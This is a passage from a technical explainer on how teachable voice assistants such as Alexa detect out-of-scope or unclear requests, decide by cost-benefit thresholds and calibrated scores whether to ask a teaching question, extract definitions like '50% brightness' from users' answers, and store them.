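|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, extra intent | 100 | 96.9% | 40.3% |
| BERT, extra intent | 250 | 96.7% | 59.2% |
| BERT, threshold | none, but 100 to help set the threshold | 96.2% | 52.3% |
| BERT, two classifiers | 250 | 94.4% | 46.5% |
| RoBERTa, extra intent | 250 | 96.0% | 58.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | none | 89.2% | 85.6% |

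Claude misses far fewer out-of-scope requests than RoBERTa, but it also rejects more supported ones. Claude wrongly rejected about 160 of the 4,500 supported requests and RoBERTa about 10, calculated from the recall and F1 that Rodrigues and Vas report. Such false alarms matter more in a teachable assistant, although Larson and colleagues considered them a minor problem because the user can try again. If a teachable assistant rejects "set the living room light to study mode" as out of scope, the user loses the chance to explain "study mode", and repeating the request in the same words won't help.

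Claude was also slower, typically taking 981 milliseconds to respond, compared with 2.4 milliseconds for RoBERTa. Rodrigues and Vas suggest adding a language model to a fast classifier where out-of-scope requests are a safety concern. *Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations* (2025) reports that language models detect these requests better when they choose from a shorter list of intents. Shortening the list raised overall accuracy by 8% to 12% for two models.

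Many requests in CLINC150 are far from anything an assistant for lamps and heating would do. Near misses, such as a request to flash the lights when the doorbell rings, may be harder to recognise. *Are Pretrained Transformers Robust in Intent Classification?* (2021) describes a way to test for them. The researchers removed five of the 15 intents in each of two CLINC150 fields, banking and credit cards, and used requests for those intents as out-of-scope examples. A smart-home team could do the same with some of its own intents.

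### Requests with no gap and speech meant for someone else

If every slot value matches a stored value and the device allows the request, the assistant should carry it out. The stored values must include everything the user has already taught the assistant. Otherwise, the assistant will ask about "study mode" again a week later and may replace a good definition with a worse one.

A request can be clear even when a word is missing or unfamiliar. *Clarification Questions with Feedback*, by Stoyanchev, Liu and Hirschberg, describes an experiment in which people read sentences with some words missing and, in over 60% of cases, chose to continue the conversation without asking about them. "Set the living room light to fifty percent, kindly" contains everything an assistant needs to adjust the light, even if its tagger hasn't seen "kindly" before.

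An assistant may also overhear speech that isn't meant for it. Suppose a user says "set the living room light to", and a child across the room shouts "dinosaur mode". The transcript reads like one request with an unknown phrase. *Still Between Us?* (2026), a study of interruptions by third parties, includes a rule that the assistant should respond only to the main user when an interruption is irrelevant. The study also used a prompt to check whether a text could pass for one person's continuous speech. When it could, the assistant needs to compare voices as well as read the transcript. If it asks a teaching question without comparing them, the child may answer, and the assistant will save the child's definition to the user's account.

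### How a wrong definition spreads

A pointless teaching question takes a few seconds, but it can also leave the assistant with a wrong definition that lasts much longer. Suppose the assistant fails to recognise a cancellation and asks, "What do you mean by 'never mind'?" The annoyed user says, "Just leave the lights off." The assistant then extracts "off" from the reply and stores it as the definition of "never mind".

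The next time the user says "set the lights to, never mind", the assistant finds the stored definition and turns the lights off. The unnecessary question has led to an error that the assistant doesn't detect, so it won't ask about the phrase again. The error can also occur in other rooms, because Alexa doesn't limit a definition to the room where it learned it. According to Amazon Science, users can tell Alexa to forget either the last thing it learned or everything it has learned. Someone who has since taught it other phrases would have to erase them all to remove this one.

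This example is hypothetical, and neither Amazon Science nor Ping and colleagues report how often Alexa stored such a definition. The simplest safeguard is a list of phrases that the assistant may never redefine, including "never mind", "stop" and "cancel". The assistant should also check each answer for a cancellation before storing it.

### The order of the checks

Stoyanchev and colleagues describe four levels at which communication can fail: getting someone's attention, hearing what they said, interpreting it, and deciding what to do. It makes sense to check them in roughly that order, because a failure at one level makes the later checks unreliable. *An Analysis of Dialogue Repair in Virtual Voice Assistants* includes a case where a user asked Siri how long it takes to get from Balmes street to a place whose name was unintelligible. Siri replied that it couldn't give traffic information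 for that location. The reply suggests a limit on what Siri can do, but the problem was that it had not heard the name.

The assistant should check for cancellations before checking for misheard words, so that it doesn't ask someone to repeat part of a request they have dropped. After every reply from the user, it should run the checks again from the first one, because the reply may itself be a cancellation.

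Every check will also stop some requests that the user could have explained. If each of the seven checks below stopped 3% of these requests, and the errors were independent, together they would stop about 19%. Developers should therefore measure the combined loss as well as the accuracy of each check. A request that passes all seven goes on to the learned relevance score.

| Order | Case | Signal | Response |
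|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Speech meant for someone else | A different voice, or no sign that the speaker is addressing the assistant | Ignore it |
| 2 | Cut-off speech | A required slot is empty and the last word needs something after it | Wait, then ask for the missing detail |
| 3 | Cancelled request | A phrase such as "never mind" that doesn't fit the slot | Drop the request and say "OK" |
| 4 | Misheard words | The recogniser has low confidence in particular words | Ask the user to repeat or spell those words |
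| 5 | Out-of-scope request | No supported intent fits | Say what the assistant can't help with |
| 6 | Unsupported action | The software can interpret the value, but the device doesn't allow it | Confirm a likely slip, otherwise state the limit |
| 7 | No gap | Every value the action needs is on file and permitted | Carry out the request |

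## Scoring whether a request is worth a question

A request can pass all seven checks and still not be worth asking about, because each check detects only one kind of problem. Ping and colleagues therefore trained their parser to give every request a relevance score, which estimates how likely it is that the user could fill the gap with an explanation the assistant can carry out. They call such requests teachable. The assistant asks only if the score is above a threshold. The main difficulties are choosing that threshold and making the score match the actual probability that a request is teachable.

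### The relevance head

BERT's software puts a marker before the first word of each request. The marker gets a vector just as the words do, and because it has no meaning of its own, training can turn its vector into a summary of the whole request. The relevance head passes this vector through a small network with two outputs, a score z₁ for "teachable" and a score z₀ for "not teachable". Softmax converts them into a probability:

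p = exp(z₁) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₀)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(z₁ − z₀)))

p depends only on the difference between the two scores. If "set the living room light to study mode" gets 1.2 and −0.2, the difference is 1.4 and p is 80%. The slot head separately finds the words to ask about.

The loss is the usual cross-entropy, with y = 1 for a teachable request and y = 0 for any other:

L_rel = −½ (y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p))

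A score of 80% costs 0.11 if the request really is teachable and 0.80 if it isn't.

Ping and colleagues first trained BERT on chunk labels alone for two passes through the data, then on slots and relevance together, weighted equally, for two more. The second stage has no chunk loss, so nothing in it preserves what BERT learned about phrase boundaries.

### Amazon's internal data

Crowd workers wrote requests, with and without personal phrases, for actions that Alexa supports in several domains, and annotators marked the personal phrases. The researchers synthesised the "not teachable" class, which includes requests with no unknown phrase, requests outside Alexa's domains, and ungrammatical or incomplete requests.

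This list omits unsupported actions, such as setting a light to fifty degrees, and doesn't mention cancelled requests, although the paper gives both as reasons for the score. Cancelled requests may be among the incomplete ones, since Amazon Science reports that training covered them. Synthesised examples are also a risk because, if people wrote the teachable requests and a program produced many of the others, the model can score well by recognising the program's style.

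### Fewer needless questions, more missed gaps

The table compares the paper's "single-task" model, which has only the slot and relevance heads, with one that also had the chunk training. The last three columns convert the percentages into counts, assuming a test of 10,000 teachable requests with one unknown phrase each.

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | Gaps found | Gaps missed | Needless questions |
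|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-task | 90.86 | 91.72 | 91.29 | 9,172 | 828 | 923 |
| Multi-task | 93.24 | 84.86 | 88.86 | 8,486 | 1,514 | 615 |

Chunk training avoids 308 needless questions but misses 686 more gaps, or about 2.2 missed gaps for each question avoided. It is worthwhile only if a needless question does more than twice as much harm as a useful one does good.

The comparison may also be unfair to the single-task model. Raising its threshold would make it ask less often, which should increase precision and reduce recall, and it might then match the multi-task model on both. Ping and colleagues report one precision-recall point for each model and don't give the thresholds or say whether they counted phrases or whole requests. If they counted phrases, some of the "needless questions" are only phrases whose boundaries the model got wrong.

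The results combine all kinds of unteachable request, so a model that rejected every out-of-domain request and no incomplete ones could have produced the same figures.

When a request contains two unknown phrases, a single score for the whole request doesn't show which one is worth asking about. In "set the light to study mode when my team scores", the user can explain both "study mode" and "my team", but an assistant without sports results can use only the first explanation. A developer could instead average the vectors of the words in each marked phrase and score each phrase separately, but would need a label for each phrase.

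### Deriving the threshold

Let b be the benefit of a useful question and c the cost of a needless one, both compared with not asking. If the request is teachable with probability p, the expected gain from asking is p × b − (1 − p) × c. This is positive when:

p > c / (b + c)

To put numbers on b and c, suppose that carrying out a request correctly is worth 1 and that the time and patience a question takes from the user are also worth 1. If the user will say "study mode" four times in all, counting today, a successful question gains 4 − 1 = 3 and a needless one loses 1. With b = 3 and c = 1, the assistant should ask when p is above 25%, which means asking about many requests that probably aren't teachable. At p = 40%, the expected gain is 1.2 − 0.6 = 0.6.

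If the user will say the phrase only once, b is 1 − 1 = 0 and the threshold is 100%, so a teaching question is never worth asking. If one teaching session in five fails to produce a usable definition, b falls from 3 to 0.8 × 4 − 1 = 2.2 and the threshold rises to 31%.

In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) derives the general form of this rule and warns against measuring costs and benefits from different baselines. For example, a team that scores a useful question as +3 and a missed gap as −3 counts the same benefit twice, which lowers the threshold to 1/7, or about 14%.

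With b = 3 and c = 1, Amazon's single-task model has a higher net value than its multi-task model, 26,593 against 24,843. That result depends on the mix of requests. If unteachable requests were ten times as common in use, relative to teachable ones, as they were in the test, needless questions would increase about tenfold, the single-task model's precision would fall to about 50%, and the multi-task model would have the higher net value. The two models have equal net value when unteachable requests are about 6.7 times as common as in the test. Amazon has not published the proportions in either its test data or its traffic.

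### When the action cannot be undone

Suppose a user says "delete the lake photos", and the assistant will guess which album they mean unless it asks. A useful question then also keeps it from deleting the wrong photos. If preventing that mistake adds 96 to b, b rises from 3 to 99 and the threshold drops to 1%.

An assistant that can decline instead of guessing doesn't face that loss, so b is 3 again and the threshold is back at 25%. The extra caution then belongs instead in deciding how sure the assistant must be before it acts without asking.

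Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* analyses the choice between doing nothing, asking, and going ahead in LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's email and offered to schedule meetings. LookOut chose based on its estimate of the probability that the user wanted an appointment. The expected value of each option is a straight line when plotted against this probability, and the best option changes where the lines cross.

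For the photos, let q be the probability that the assistant has picked the right album, and let the outcomes have these values:

| Option | Right album | Wrong album |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Ask "Do you mean this album?" | 3 | −1 |
| Delete without asking | 4 | −L |

Asking is better than doing nothing when q is above 25%, and deleting is better than asking when q is above (L − 1) / L. If the user can restore the photos with some trouble and L is 4, the second threshold is 75%, so the assistant should ask when q is between 25% and 75%. If the photos are gone for good and L is 100, only the second threshold changes, and the assistant should ask when q is between 25% and 99%.

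The burden of a question also varies with the moment. Horvitz notes that unwanted help does more harm to someone absorbed in other work. LookOut let users set either the values or the two thresholds. How far a threshold moves depends on which outcomes the extra burden affects. If a tired user minds only needless questions, c might rise from 1 to 2, which raises the 25% threshold to 40%. If the user minds every question equally, b also falls from 3 to 2 and the threshold rises to 50%. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) makes the same distinction in a more general model.

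People weigh uncertainty and the seriousness of a mistake in a similar way, though less sharply. In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) had 118 people read instructions that left something open and rate, from 0 to 100, how likely they were to ask about it. Some possible mistakes were trivial, such as opening the wrong kitchen cabinet, and others were serious, such as breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer. A little uncertainty raised the ratings by an estimated 19.9 points compared with none, and further uncertainty added almost nothing. Ratings were an estimated 4.5 points higher when the possible mistake was serious than when it was trivial.

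A program can also estimate the value of a question separately for each request. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that has a language model list what the user might mean, simulate the answer to a possible question under each meaning, and judge how much better the resulting action would be. The program asks only if the expected improvement outweighs the burden of asking. In simulated cooking tasks with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk, it satisfied 56% to 59% of preferences when given examples from other users. A model trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions.

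When the simulated users could correct a wrong answer afterwards, the program asked fewer questions, because a correction provides the same information. Relying on corrections would suit a lamp, where a bad guess does little harm, but users seldom objected in the 2024 home study. Even a user who objects by saying "no, brighter" hasn't defined "study mode".

### Checking that 30% means 30%

The threshold works only if the score is calibrated, meaning that about 30% of the requests with a score of 30% are teachable. Suppose only 12% of them are. The formula predicts an average gain of 0.2 per question (0.3 × 3 − 0.7 × 1), but the average result is a loss of 0.52.

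To check calibration, a team collects labelled requests that it didn't use in training, groups them by score, and compares the average score in each group with the share that is teachable. The expected calibration error is the average difference, weighted by the size of each group. Here is an invented example with 1,000 requests:

| Score range | Requests | Average score | Actually teachable | Difference |
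|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 500 | 8% | 6% | 2 points |
| 20–40% | 200 | 30% | 12% | 18 points |
| 40–100% | 300 | 85% | 81% | 4 points |

The overall error is only 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 18 + 0.3 × 4 = 5.8 points, but the score is off by 18 points in the middle group, which contains the 25% threshold. A plot of the groups, called a reliability diagram, would make this easy to see. The team should use narrower groups near the threshold, with enough requests in each for a stable percentage.

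BERT is fairly well calibrated on data like its training data and much less so elsewhere. Desai and Durrett (2020), in *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, trained it on three language tasks. Its calibration error was 2.5 to 2.7 points on test data from the same source as the training data and 7.0 to 12.6 points on data from a different source. Temperature scaling reduced the same-source error to about 1 point but left one of the different-source errors at 12.8. Real users' requests will differ from the crowd-written and synthesised requests used to train a relevance head, so the head's calibration should be checked on real requests.

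Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme (2022) found in *Calibrated Interpretation* that calibration also varied by model and dataset among systems that translate language into executable programs, so a team can't rely on another system's figures. *Did You Mean...?* (2023) reports that the same kind of system executed 76% fewer incorrect programs when it rejected any program below a tuned confidence threshold, though this made the system somewhat less usable.

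A common cause of miscalibration is that the share of teachable requests differs between training and use. Elkan proves how to correct for this. In terms of the relevance head, the correction adds a constant to z₁ − z₀:

log(r′ / (1 − r′)) − log(r / (1 − r))

Here r is the teachable share in training and r′ is the teachable share in use. If they are 50% and 10%, the constant is −2.2. Adding it lowers the "study mode" request's difference from 1.4 to −0.8 and its score from 80% to 31%. The assistant should still ask about that request, but not about one whose score falls from 60% to 14%.

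Platt scaling can make this correction because it multiplies the difference by one constant and adds another, fitting both to labelled requests. Temperature scaling can't, because with two classes it leaves a score of 50% at 50%. Elkan's formula assumes that only the proportions of teachable and unteachable requests change, and that requests of each kind look the same as in training. Synthesised negatives probably break that assumption, so the team should apply the correction and then repeat the check.

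### What Alexa's logs indicate about asking

In *Deciding Whether to Ask Clarifying Questions in Large-Scale Spoken Language Understanding*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2021) used the logs of a large commercial assistant to examine how often a question would have been worthwhile. They selected requests with signs of ambiguity and counted a question as necessary if the user seemed dissatisfied with what the assistant did. The table gives the counts for their test set. The last column applies b = 3 and c = 1 to a policy of always asking.

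| Sign of ambiguity | Requests | Worth a question | Share | Net value per 100 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two similar transcriptions | 4.6 million | 780,000 | 17% | −32 |
| Two likely intents | 4.5 million | 491,000 | 11% | −56 |
| Two likely interpretations overall | 343,000 | 92,000 | 27% | +8 |
| Loud background noise | 18.2 million | 3.8 million | 21% | −16 |
| Cut-off request | 2.8 million | 1.7 million | 61% | +144 |
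| All | 30.4 million | 6.9 million | 23% | −8 |

Asking is clearly worthwhile when a request is cut off, but for most other kinds of request it is worse than acting on the assistant's best interpretation, which usually satisfied the user. This comparison covers ordinary clarification questions, and a teaching question can be worth more because the assistant can reuse the answer.

The assistant never asked any of these questions. A separate model judged satisfaction from the request, the response and what the user said next. A dissatisfied user might not have welcomed a question or been able to answer it. The 23% is therefore closer to the share of ambiguous requests that went wrong than to the share a question would have fixed.

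Always asking has an F1 of about 37% on this data. Kim and colleagues' best model improved on that by 81%, to about 67%. The improvements they report for individual kinds of ambiguity can't all be right as printed, because always asking scores about 76% on cut-off requests, and the reported 87% improvement would take F1 above 100%.

Their model receives the words of the request, the competing interpretations with their confidences, the noise level, and whether the user has just repeated the request. F1 fell by 38% when they removed the information about interpretations and confidences, and by 16% when they removed the words. According to its formula, Amazon's relevance head uses only the words. The words can't show whether a lamp allows a setting or whether the user has already defined a phrase, so a developer has good reason to add this information to the head's input.

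Once an assistant is in use, users' responses to its questions provide better labels than a satisfaction model. Kim and colleagues suggest counting a question as unnecessary if the user picks the interpretation the assistant would have chosen without asking. If the user teaches the assistant a definition and goes on to use it, that is good evidence that the question was worthwhile. These labels cover only requests that scored above the threshold, so the team would also have to ask about a small random sample of those below it.

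## Asking the question and learning from the answer

Once the assistant decides to ask about a phrase, it has to word the question, find the definition in the user's reply, and store it for next time. The wording affects the later steps because a vague question tends to get a vague answer.

### A fixed question or one fitted to the slot

Jia and colleagues used the same template for every phrase, "Can you define '...'?" They suggested that a system that could predict a phrase's type could ask a more natural question, such as "When is Bob's birthday?" In an example from Ping and colleagues, a user asks for an alarm for "my baseball practice", and the assistant replies, "When is your baseball practice?" The table compares the template with questions fitted to each phrase. The fitted questions for the last two phrases are invented.

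| Unknown phrase | Slot type | Fixed template | Fitted question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob's birthday | date | Can you define "Bob's birthday"? | When is Bob's birthday? |
| my baseball practice | time | Can you define "my baseball practice"? | When is your baseball practice? |
| my parents' house | location | Can you define "my parents' house"? | What is your parents' address? |
| study mode | light setting | Can you define "study mode"? | What brightness or colour is study mode? |

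A question tailored to the missing information shows the user what kind of answer the assistant can use. A user asked to define "study mode" might reasonably reply that it's how they like the light when they study, which doesn't give the assistant a setting to apply. Asking about brightness or colour makes that reply less likely.

But a fitted question can go wrong in more ways. If the tagger mistakes "study mode" for a playlist, the assistant asks which songs are in it, whereas the template would still have worked. Jia and colleagues point out that the assistant should also change "my birthday" to "your birthday" when it asks about it. Boundary errors also do more damage. If the detector marks "on my brother's next birthday", the template puts the extra "on" inside quotation marks, where it does little harm, but the fitted question becomes "When is on my brother's next birthday?" A developer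 should therefore remove leading prepositions and use the template whenever the slot type is uncertain.

A tailored question should also include the phrase the assistant didn't understand, as in "What brightness is study mode?" Otherwise, the assistant will learn only what brightness to set today, not what "study mode" means.

Alexa's questions went from broad to narrow. In the launch example from Amazon Science, Alexa says it doesn't know what study mode is and asks, "Can you teach me?" A user in a hurry can say "no". Otherwise, Alexa asks what the user means by "study mode", and asks for "a value for brightness or color" only if it can't use that answer. Starting broad allows for definitions the designers didn't expect, but a user who answers vaguely has to answer twice. When the slot type is clear, as it is for the lamp, starting with the narrow question would probably save time.

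### Offering options

The assistant can also suggest answers. *Enhanced Car Control capability allows customers to personalize their Alexa in-vehicle experience* (Gore, 2021) describes a driver who says, "Alexa, I'm hot." Alexa checks what the car can do and offers to lower the temperature by 5 degrees or roll down the window. Because Alexa offers only actions it can carry out, the driver's answer is almost certain to be usable.

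People seem to like being offered options when a chatbot misunderstands them. *Resilient Chatbots* (Ashktorab, Jain and colleagues, 2019) found that users prefer repairs that list options, according to *Additional information*, a help page from the chatbot company OpenDialog. *Troubleshooting Conversations* (2024) reports an experiment comparing three responses to a misunderstanding: asking the user to rephrase, suggesting what the user might have meant, and being polite. Suggestions made the chatbot seem more accurate and more likable.

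Users also prefer focused questions. *Curiosity by Design* (2025) presents a coding assistant that asks clarification questions. Users compared its questions with a baseline system's on a five-point scale, where 3 meant no difference. They favoured the assistant's questions for precision and focus in 68% of cases, with an average rating of 3.9. The advantage was smaller for how well the questions fitted the context.

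All of this evidence concerns chatbots that misunderstood a request or needed more detail, and much of it measures what people liked. A list of options may be less suitable for teaching. If the assistant offers 25%, 50% and 75% brightness, a user whose reading mode is 40% may settle for 50%, and the assistant will then use the wrong value every time. Options work best when there are only a few possible actions, as in the car. For a number, an open question with an example is safer.

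A team can prepare good questions in advance for each slot type. For *Is That Clear?* (2026), a study of how clarification questions affect people's use of language models, researchers used GPT-5 to generate three candidate questions for each of 18 decisions. Two of them rated whether each question asked about a meaningful preference that could affect the decision, and they kept the best one for each decision. The same test would rule out asking what colour study mode should be if the lamp only has white light.

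On a screen, the assistant can show a provisional result together with its question. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) describes a health assistant that did this in two layouts. Six participants preferred the answer in a separate column, four preferred it directly above the questions, and one had no preference. They all wanted to see the full answer without clicking. For the lamp, the provisional result could be a brightness slider that the user can correct by hand.

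### Five kinds of difficult answer

Ping and colleagues list five ways answers cause trouble. The examples in the table come from them and from Amazon Science, except the incomplete answer, which is invented.

| Difficulty | Example | What the assistant needs to do |
|---|---|---|
| Verbose | "I meant red not blue" | Extract "red" and ignore "blue" |
| Distracted | "What's the weather outside?" | Notice that this is a new request |
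| Incomplete | "On Thursday", for an alarm | Ask for the time as well |
| Unusable | "Set it to a good brightness level for reading" | Ask a simpler question |
| Context-dependent | "Make it brighter" | Work out what "it" is and how bright it is now |

The unusable answer is the easiest to mistake for a good one because it contains the word "brightness" and another person would understand it, but it doesn't specify a value to set the lamp to.

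An answer that depends on context can cause trouble later, even if the assistant interprets it correctly at the time. Suppose a user defines "study mode" as "make it brighter" when the lamp is at 40%, and the assistant raises it to 50%. If the assistant stores "make it brighter" as the definition, each request for study mode will raise the brightness again. It should check that 50% is bright enough, then store that value.

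### Extracting "50% brightness"

Ping and colleagues trained a single model to classify the user's reply, using classes such as direct answer and new request, and to find the definition in it. In Amazon Science's example, the user hesitates when asked about study mode and then says, "I usually study at night by setting the light to 50% brightness".

1. It joins the answer to the conversation so far, which includes the original request and the assistant's question, with a marker at the front and a separator between the two parts.
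2. An encoder such as BERT turns each token into a vector.
3. A pretrained model turns the name of the slot type into another vector, and the system combines this with the vector of every token.
4. A small network with a hidden layer of 100 units processes the combined vectors. A conditional random field follows, which scores whole sequences of labels and can learn, for example, that I never comes directly after O.
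5. One output layer uses the vector of the front marker to classify the answer, here as a direct answer.
6. Another output layer labels each word B, I or O. It should label "50%" B, "brightness" I and all the other words O.
7. The assistant joins the B and I words into "50% brightness". The main language-understanding software converts this into a command for the lamp.

Step 3 matters because the answer contains two phrases that could be definitions. If the assistant had asked when the user studies, the right phrase would be "at night". Here, the slot type indicates that the right phrase is the one that describes a light setting.

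The labels in step 6 don't need slot types, because the model already receives the type as an input. This lets the model apply what it learns about answers for one type to the others. For example, "I usually" and "I meant" introduce definitions of times and places as well as of brightness.

The model labels the earlier conversation as well as the answer. This helps if the assistant asks, "Do you mean 50% brightness?" and the user says only "yes", because the definition is then in the assistant's question. The loss for the labels has one part for each:

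L_span = −(1 / 3A) Σᵢ Σₖ yᵢₖ log ŷᵢₖ − (1 / 3H) Σⱼ Σₖ yⱼₖ log ŷⱼₖ

A is the number of tokens in the answer and H the number in the earlier conversation. The index i runs over the answer, j over the earlier conversation and k over the three labels. As before, y marks the correct label and ŷ is the model's probability. Each part has its own average, so an error counts for more in the shorter part. With 4 tokens in the answer and 20 in the earlier conversation, an error in the answer counts five times as much.

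The total loss combines this with the cross-entropy loss for classifying the answer:

L = α L_answer + (1 − α) L_span

Ping and colleagues chose α on separate validation data. They tested three encoders, of which RoBERTa and ALBERT are variants of BERT.

| Encoder | Precision, public data | Recall, public data | F1, public data | Precision, internal data | Recall, internal data | F1, internal data |
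|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 91.80 | 90.89 | 91.34 | 95.92 | 96.81 | 96.36 |
| BERT | 90.71 | 90.01 | 90.36 | 95.57 | 96.03 | 95.80 |
| ALBERT | 89.93 | 90.53 | 90.23 | 95.41 | 95.08 | 95.24 |

The choice of encoder makes little difference. Scores are lower on the public data, the restaurant conversations, even though the answers there are cooperative. The main reason is probably the inconsistent labelling of prepositions, which accounted for nearly half of the errors. Without those mismatches, RoBERTa's F1 would be about 95.

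Amazon's internal data include uncooperative answers, which makes 96.36 the more impressive result. But Ping and colleagues don't report how many answers were uncooperative or the score for each kind of difficulty. If most answers were direct, a model could score 96 while handling "make it brighter" badly.

### Pasting in the whole answer

The 2017 system had no separate model for reading answers. It replaced the unknown phrase with the user's entire answer and ran the tagger on the result. When the user says "I need a reservation on Alice's birthday at Evvia" and explains that "Alice's birthday is March 9", the new request is:

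I need a reservation on Alice's birthday is March 9 at Evvia.

The sentence is ungrammatical, but the tagger only has to find a date and a restaurant in it.

Jia and colleagues compared this with using the tagger to extract exactly one slot value from the answer and pasting in only that value. They also tried pasting in the words that human annotators had marked as the definition. The table gives the scores for the final booking details in simulated conversations, first with the system's own questions and then with questions about exactly the right phrases.

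| Text pasted into the request | Precision, own questions | Recall, own questions | F1, own questions | Precision, right questions | Recall, right questions | F1, right questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole answer | 95.3 | 56.9 | 71.3 | 93.9 | 76.7 | 84.4 |
| One slot value found by the tagger | 96.0 | 54.4 | 69.4 | 95.3 | 71.2 | 81.5 |
| Words marked by annotators | 95.5 | 56.6 | 71.1 | 93.7 | 74.2 | 82.8 |

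Extracting the slot value from the answer before pasting it in gives slightly higher precision but lower recall than pasting in the whole answer. The tagger was trained on complete requests, so it may find nothing in a short answer, leaving the assistant nothing to paste. If the assistant pastes in the whole answer, the tagger may still find the date, because the text is closer to a normal request.

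That doesn't explain why the whole answer also did slightly better than the annotators' words, which were already the correct definition. Jia and colleagues believe the surrounding words in both the answer and the request help the tagger. "Alice's birthday is" suggests that a date will follow, and "March 9" alone has less context. But the whole answer's advantage is only 0.2 points with the system's own questions and 1.6 with the right ones. Asking about the right phrase matters far more, raising F1 by 13.1 points when the system pastes in the whole answer.

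The method worked partly because the answers were easy. The crowd workers had a date to give and no reason to change the subject. If the method pasted in the rambling answer about study mode, the request would begin "set the living room light to I usually study at night" and later mention a light again, and the assistant might mistake "study" for the name of a room. "I meant red not blue" would put two colours in the request. If the user asks about the weather instead of answering, the method pastes that in too, because it doesn't check whether the reply is an answer.

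Pasting is still a good first version for a team with little data, if the team adds a check for new requests and cancellations. A language model could also extract the definition without special training. Either way, the assistant should confirm that the result is a value the device accepts before storing anything.

### What to do after each answer

The dialogue policy chooses the assistant's next step. In Amazon's system it is another classifier built on BERT or a similar encoder. It receives the conversation so far, the definition found by the answer-reading model, that model's confidence, and the slots the main software has interpreted, and it gives each possible action a probability. Ping and colleagues list the actions. According to Amazon Science, the questions become simpler after each failure.

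| Situation | Action |
|---|---|
| The user didn't answer, or the answer was unclear | Repeat the question |
| The answer was relevant but unusable | Ask a simpler question |
| The user has drifted off the subject | Steer the conversation back |
| The user has made an unrelated request | Recognise that it is outside the teaching session |
| The definition is complete | Convert it into a command and carry out the original request |
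| The session has succeeded, or is unlikely to | End it |

For example, a user may say that study mode is a good brightness level for reading. The answer-reading model finds no usable value, so the policy chooses the simpler question about brightness or colour. The user answers "fifty percent", the main software converts that into a setting, and Alexa changes the light. Amazon's system stores the definition only after carrying out the request, which is sensible because the user can see the result and object before the assistant relies on the definition.

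If a user asks about the weather in the middle of a teaching session, the assistant should answer, because the request is clear and the assistant can fulfil it. Steering the user back to the session makes more sense after a passing remark, such as "I study too much anyway".

Neither Ping and colleagues nor Amazon Science gives a limit on the number of questions, but the earlier calculation of whether to ask applies here too. If a definition of "study mode" is still worth 4 units and each question takes 1 unit of time and patience, another question is worthwhile if it has more than a 1 in 4 chance of producing a definition. Earlier questions don't affect this, since the user has already answered them. If a second question is twice as annoying as the first, the chance has to be above 1 in 2. Repeating a question the user heard clearly will seldom have that good a chance, so the assistant should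 either ask something easier or stop.

When the assistant stops, it should still offer the user some help. It could say that it still can't set study mode and ask whether to just turn on the light.

The table gives the policy's scores. They all come from Amazon's internal data, so nobody outside the company can check them or compare another system with them.

| Measure | ALBERT | BERT | RoBERTa |
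|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 97.04 | 97.48 | 98.24 |
| Precision | 97.98 | 98.73 | 98.78 |
| Recall | 96.12 | 96.26 | 97.71 |
| Minutes per pass through the training data | 4.56 | 5.11 | 6.12 |

These scores include some help from hand-written rules based on whether the main software could interpret the definition. The scores measure how often the system chose the action annotators considered correct, not how often a teaching session succeeded. If 98% of decisions were right and errors were independent, a session with four decisions would go entirely right about 92% of the time. An error also changes what the user says next, which a test on recorded conversations can't measure.

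### Storing the definition

The simplest store is a lexicon, a list of phrases with their definitions. Jia and colleagues built one from the 178 personalised development requests. When the system found an unknown phrase, it checked the lexicon first and asked the user only if the exact phrase wasn't there. The table shows the lexicon's effect on the full 2017 procedure and on the naive baseline, with and without those requests in the tagger's training data.

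| System | F1 without lexicon | Questions per conversation | F1 with lexicon | Questions per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive baseline | 65.1 | 1.03 | 67.0 | 0.66 |
| Full procedure | 71.3 | 1.20 | 71.9 | 0.66 |
| Naive baseline, retrained tagger | 78.3 | 1.26 | 79.1 | 0.36 |
| Full procedure, retrained tagger | 71.1 | 1.20 | 72.2 | 0.49 |

For the full procedure, the lexicon cut the number of questions by 45% but hardly changed F1. This is expected, because a stored definition is no more accurate than the same definition given in answer to a question. The experiment treats all the conversations as coming from one user, which favours the lexicon because the same phrases recur often.

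The retrained baseline needed the fewest questions. Its tagger had learned the boundaries of private phrases from examples, so it probably marked more phrases exactly as they appeared in the lexicon. A lexicon that requires an exact match will miss "my study mode" or "the study mode" if the stored phrase is "study mode". Removing articles, possessives and leading prepositions before each search would help, though "my office" and "the office" can be different places.

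A useful record contains more than a phrase and its definition. For the lamp, it might include:

| Information | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase | study mode | The assistant searches for it |
| Slot type | light setting | Keeps the definition away from the thermostat |
| Value | brightness 50% | The assistant can use it without reading the answer again |
| User's own words | "...setting the light to 50% brightness" | Developers can extract the value again with a better model |
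| Speaker | the person who taught it | Separates two people's definitions |
| Place | living room | Shows where the user meant it to apply |
| Date | the day of the session | Shows which of two definitions is newer |

Alexa reuses a definition in other rooms, which saves a question and is fairly safe because of the slot type. But a ceiling light at half brightness may be much brighter than a desk lamp at the same setting. An assistant could use the old value in a new room and tell the user it has done so, so that the user can easily correct it.

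### Alexa's teaching feature since 2020

Amazon began with smart-home devices. *Amazon Rolls Out ‘Teachable AI’ Feature*, a trade report on the launch, mentions lights and thermostats.

The feature also covered statements that imply a request. If a user said "It's too dark in this room", there was no unknown phrase to define, so Alexa looked for a suitable action among those available, such as turning on a light. A model checked that the action made sense before Alexa stored it. Alexa could then respond to "I can't see anything here" in the same way.

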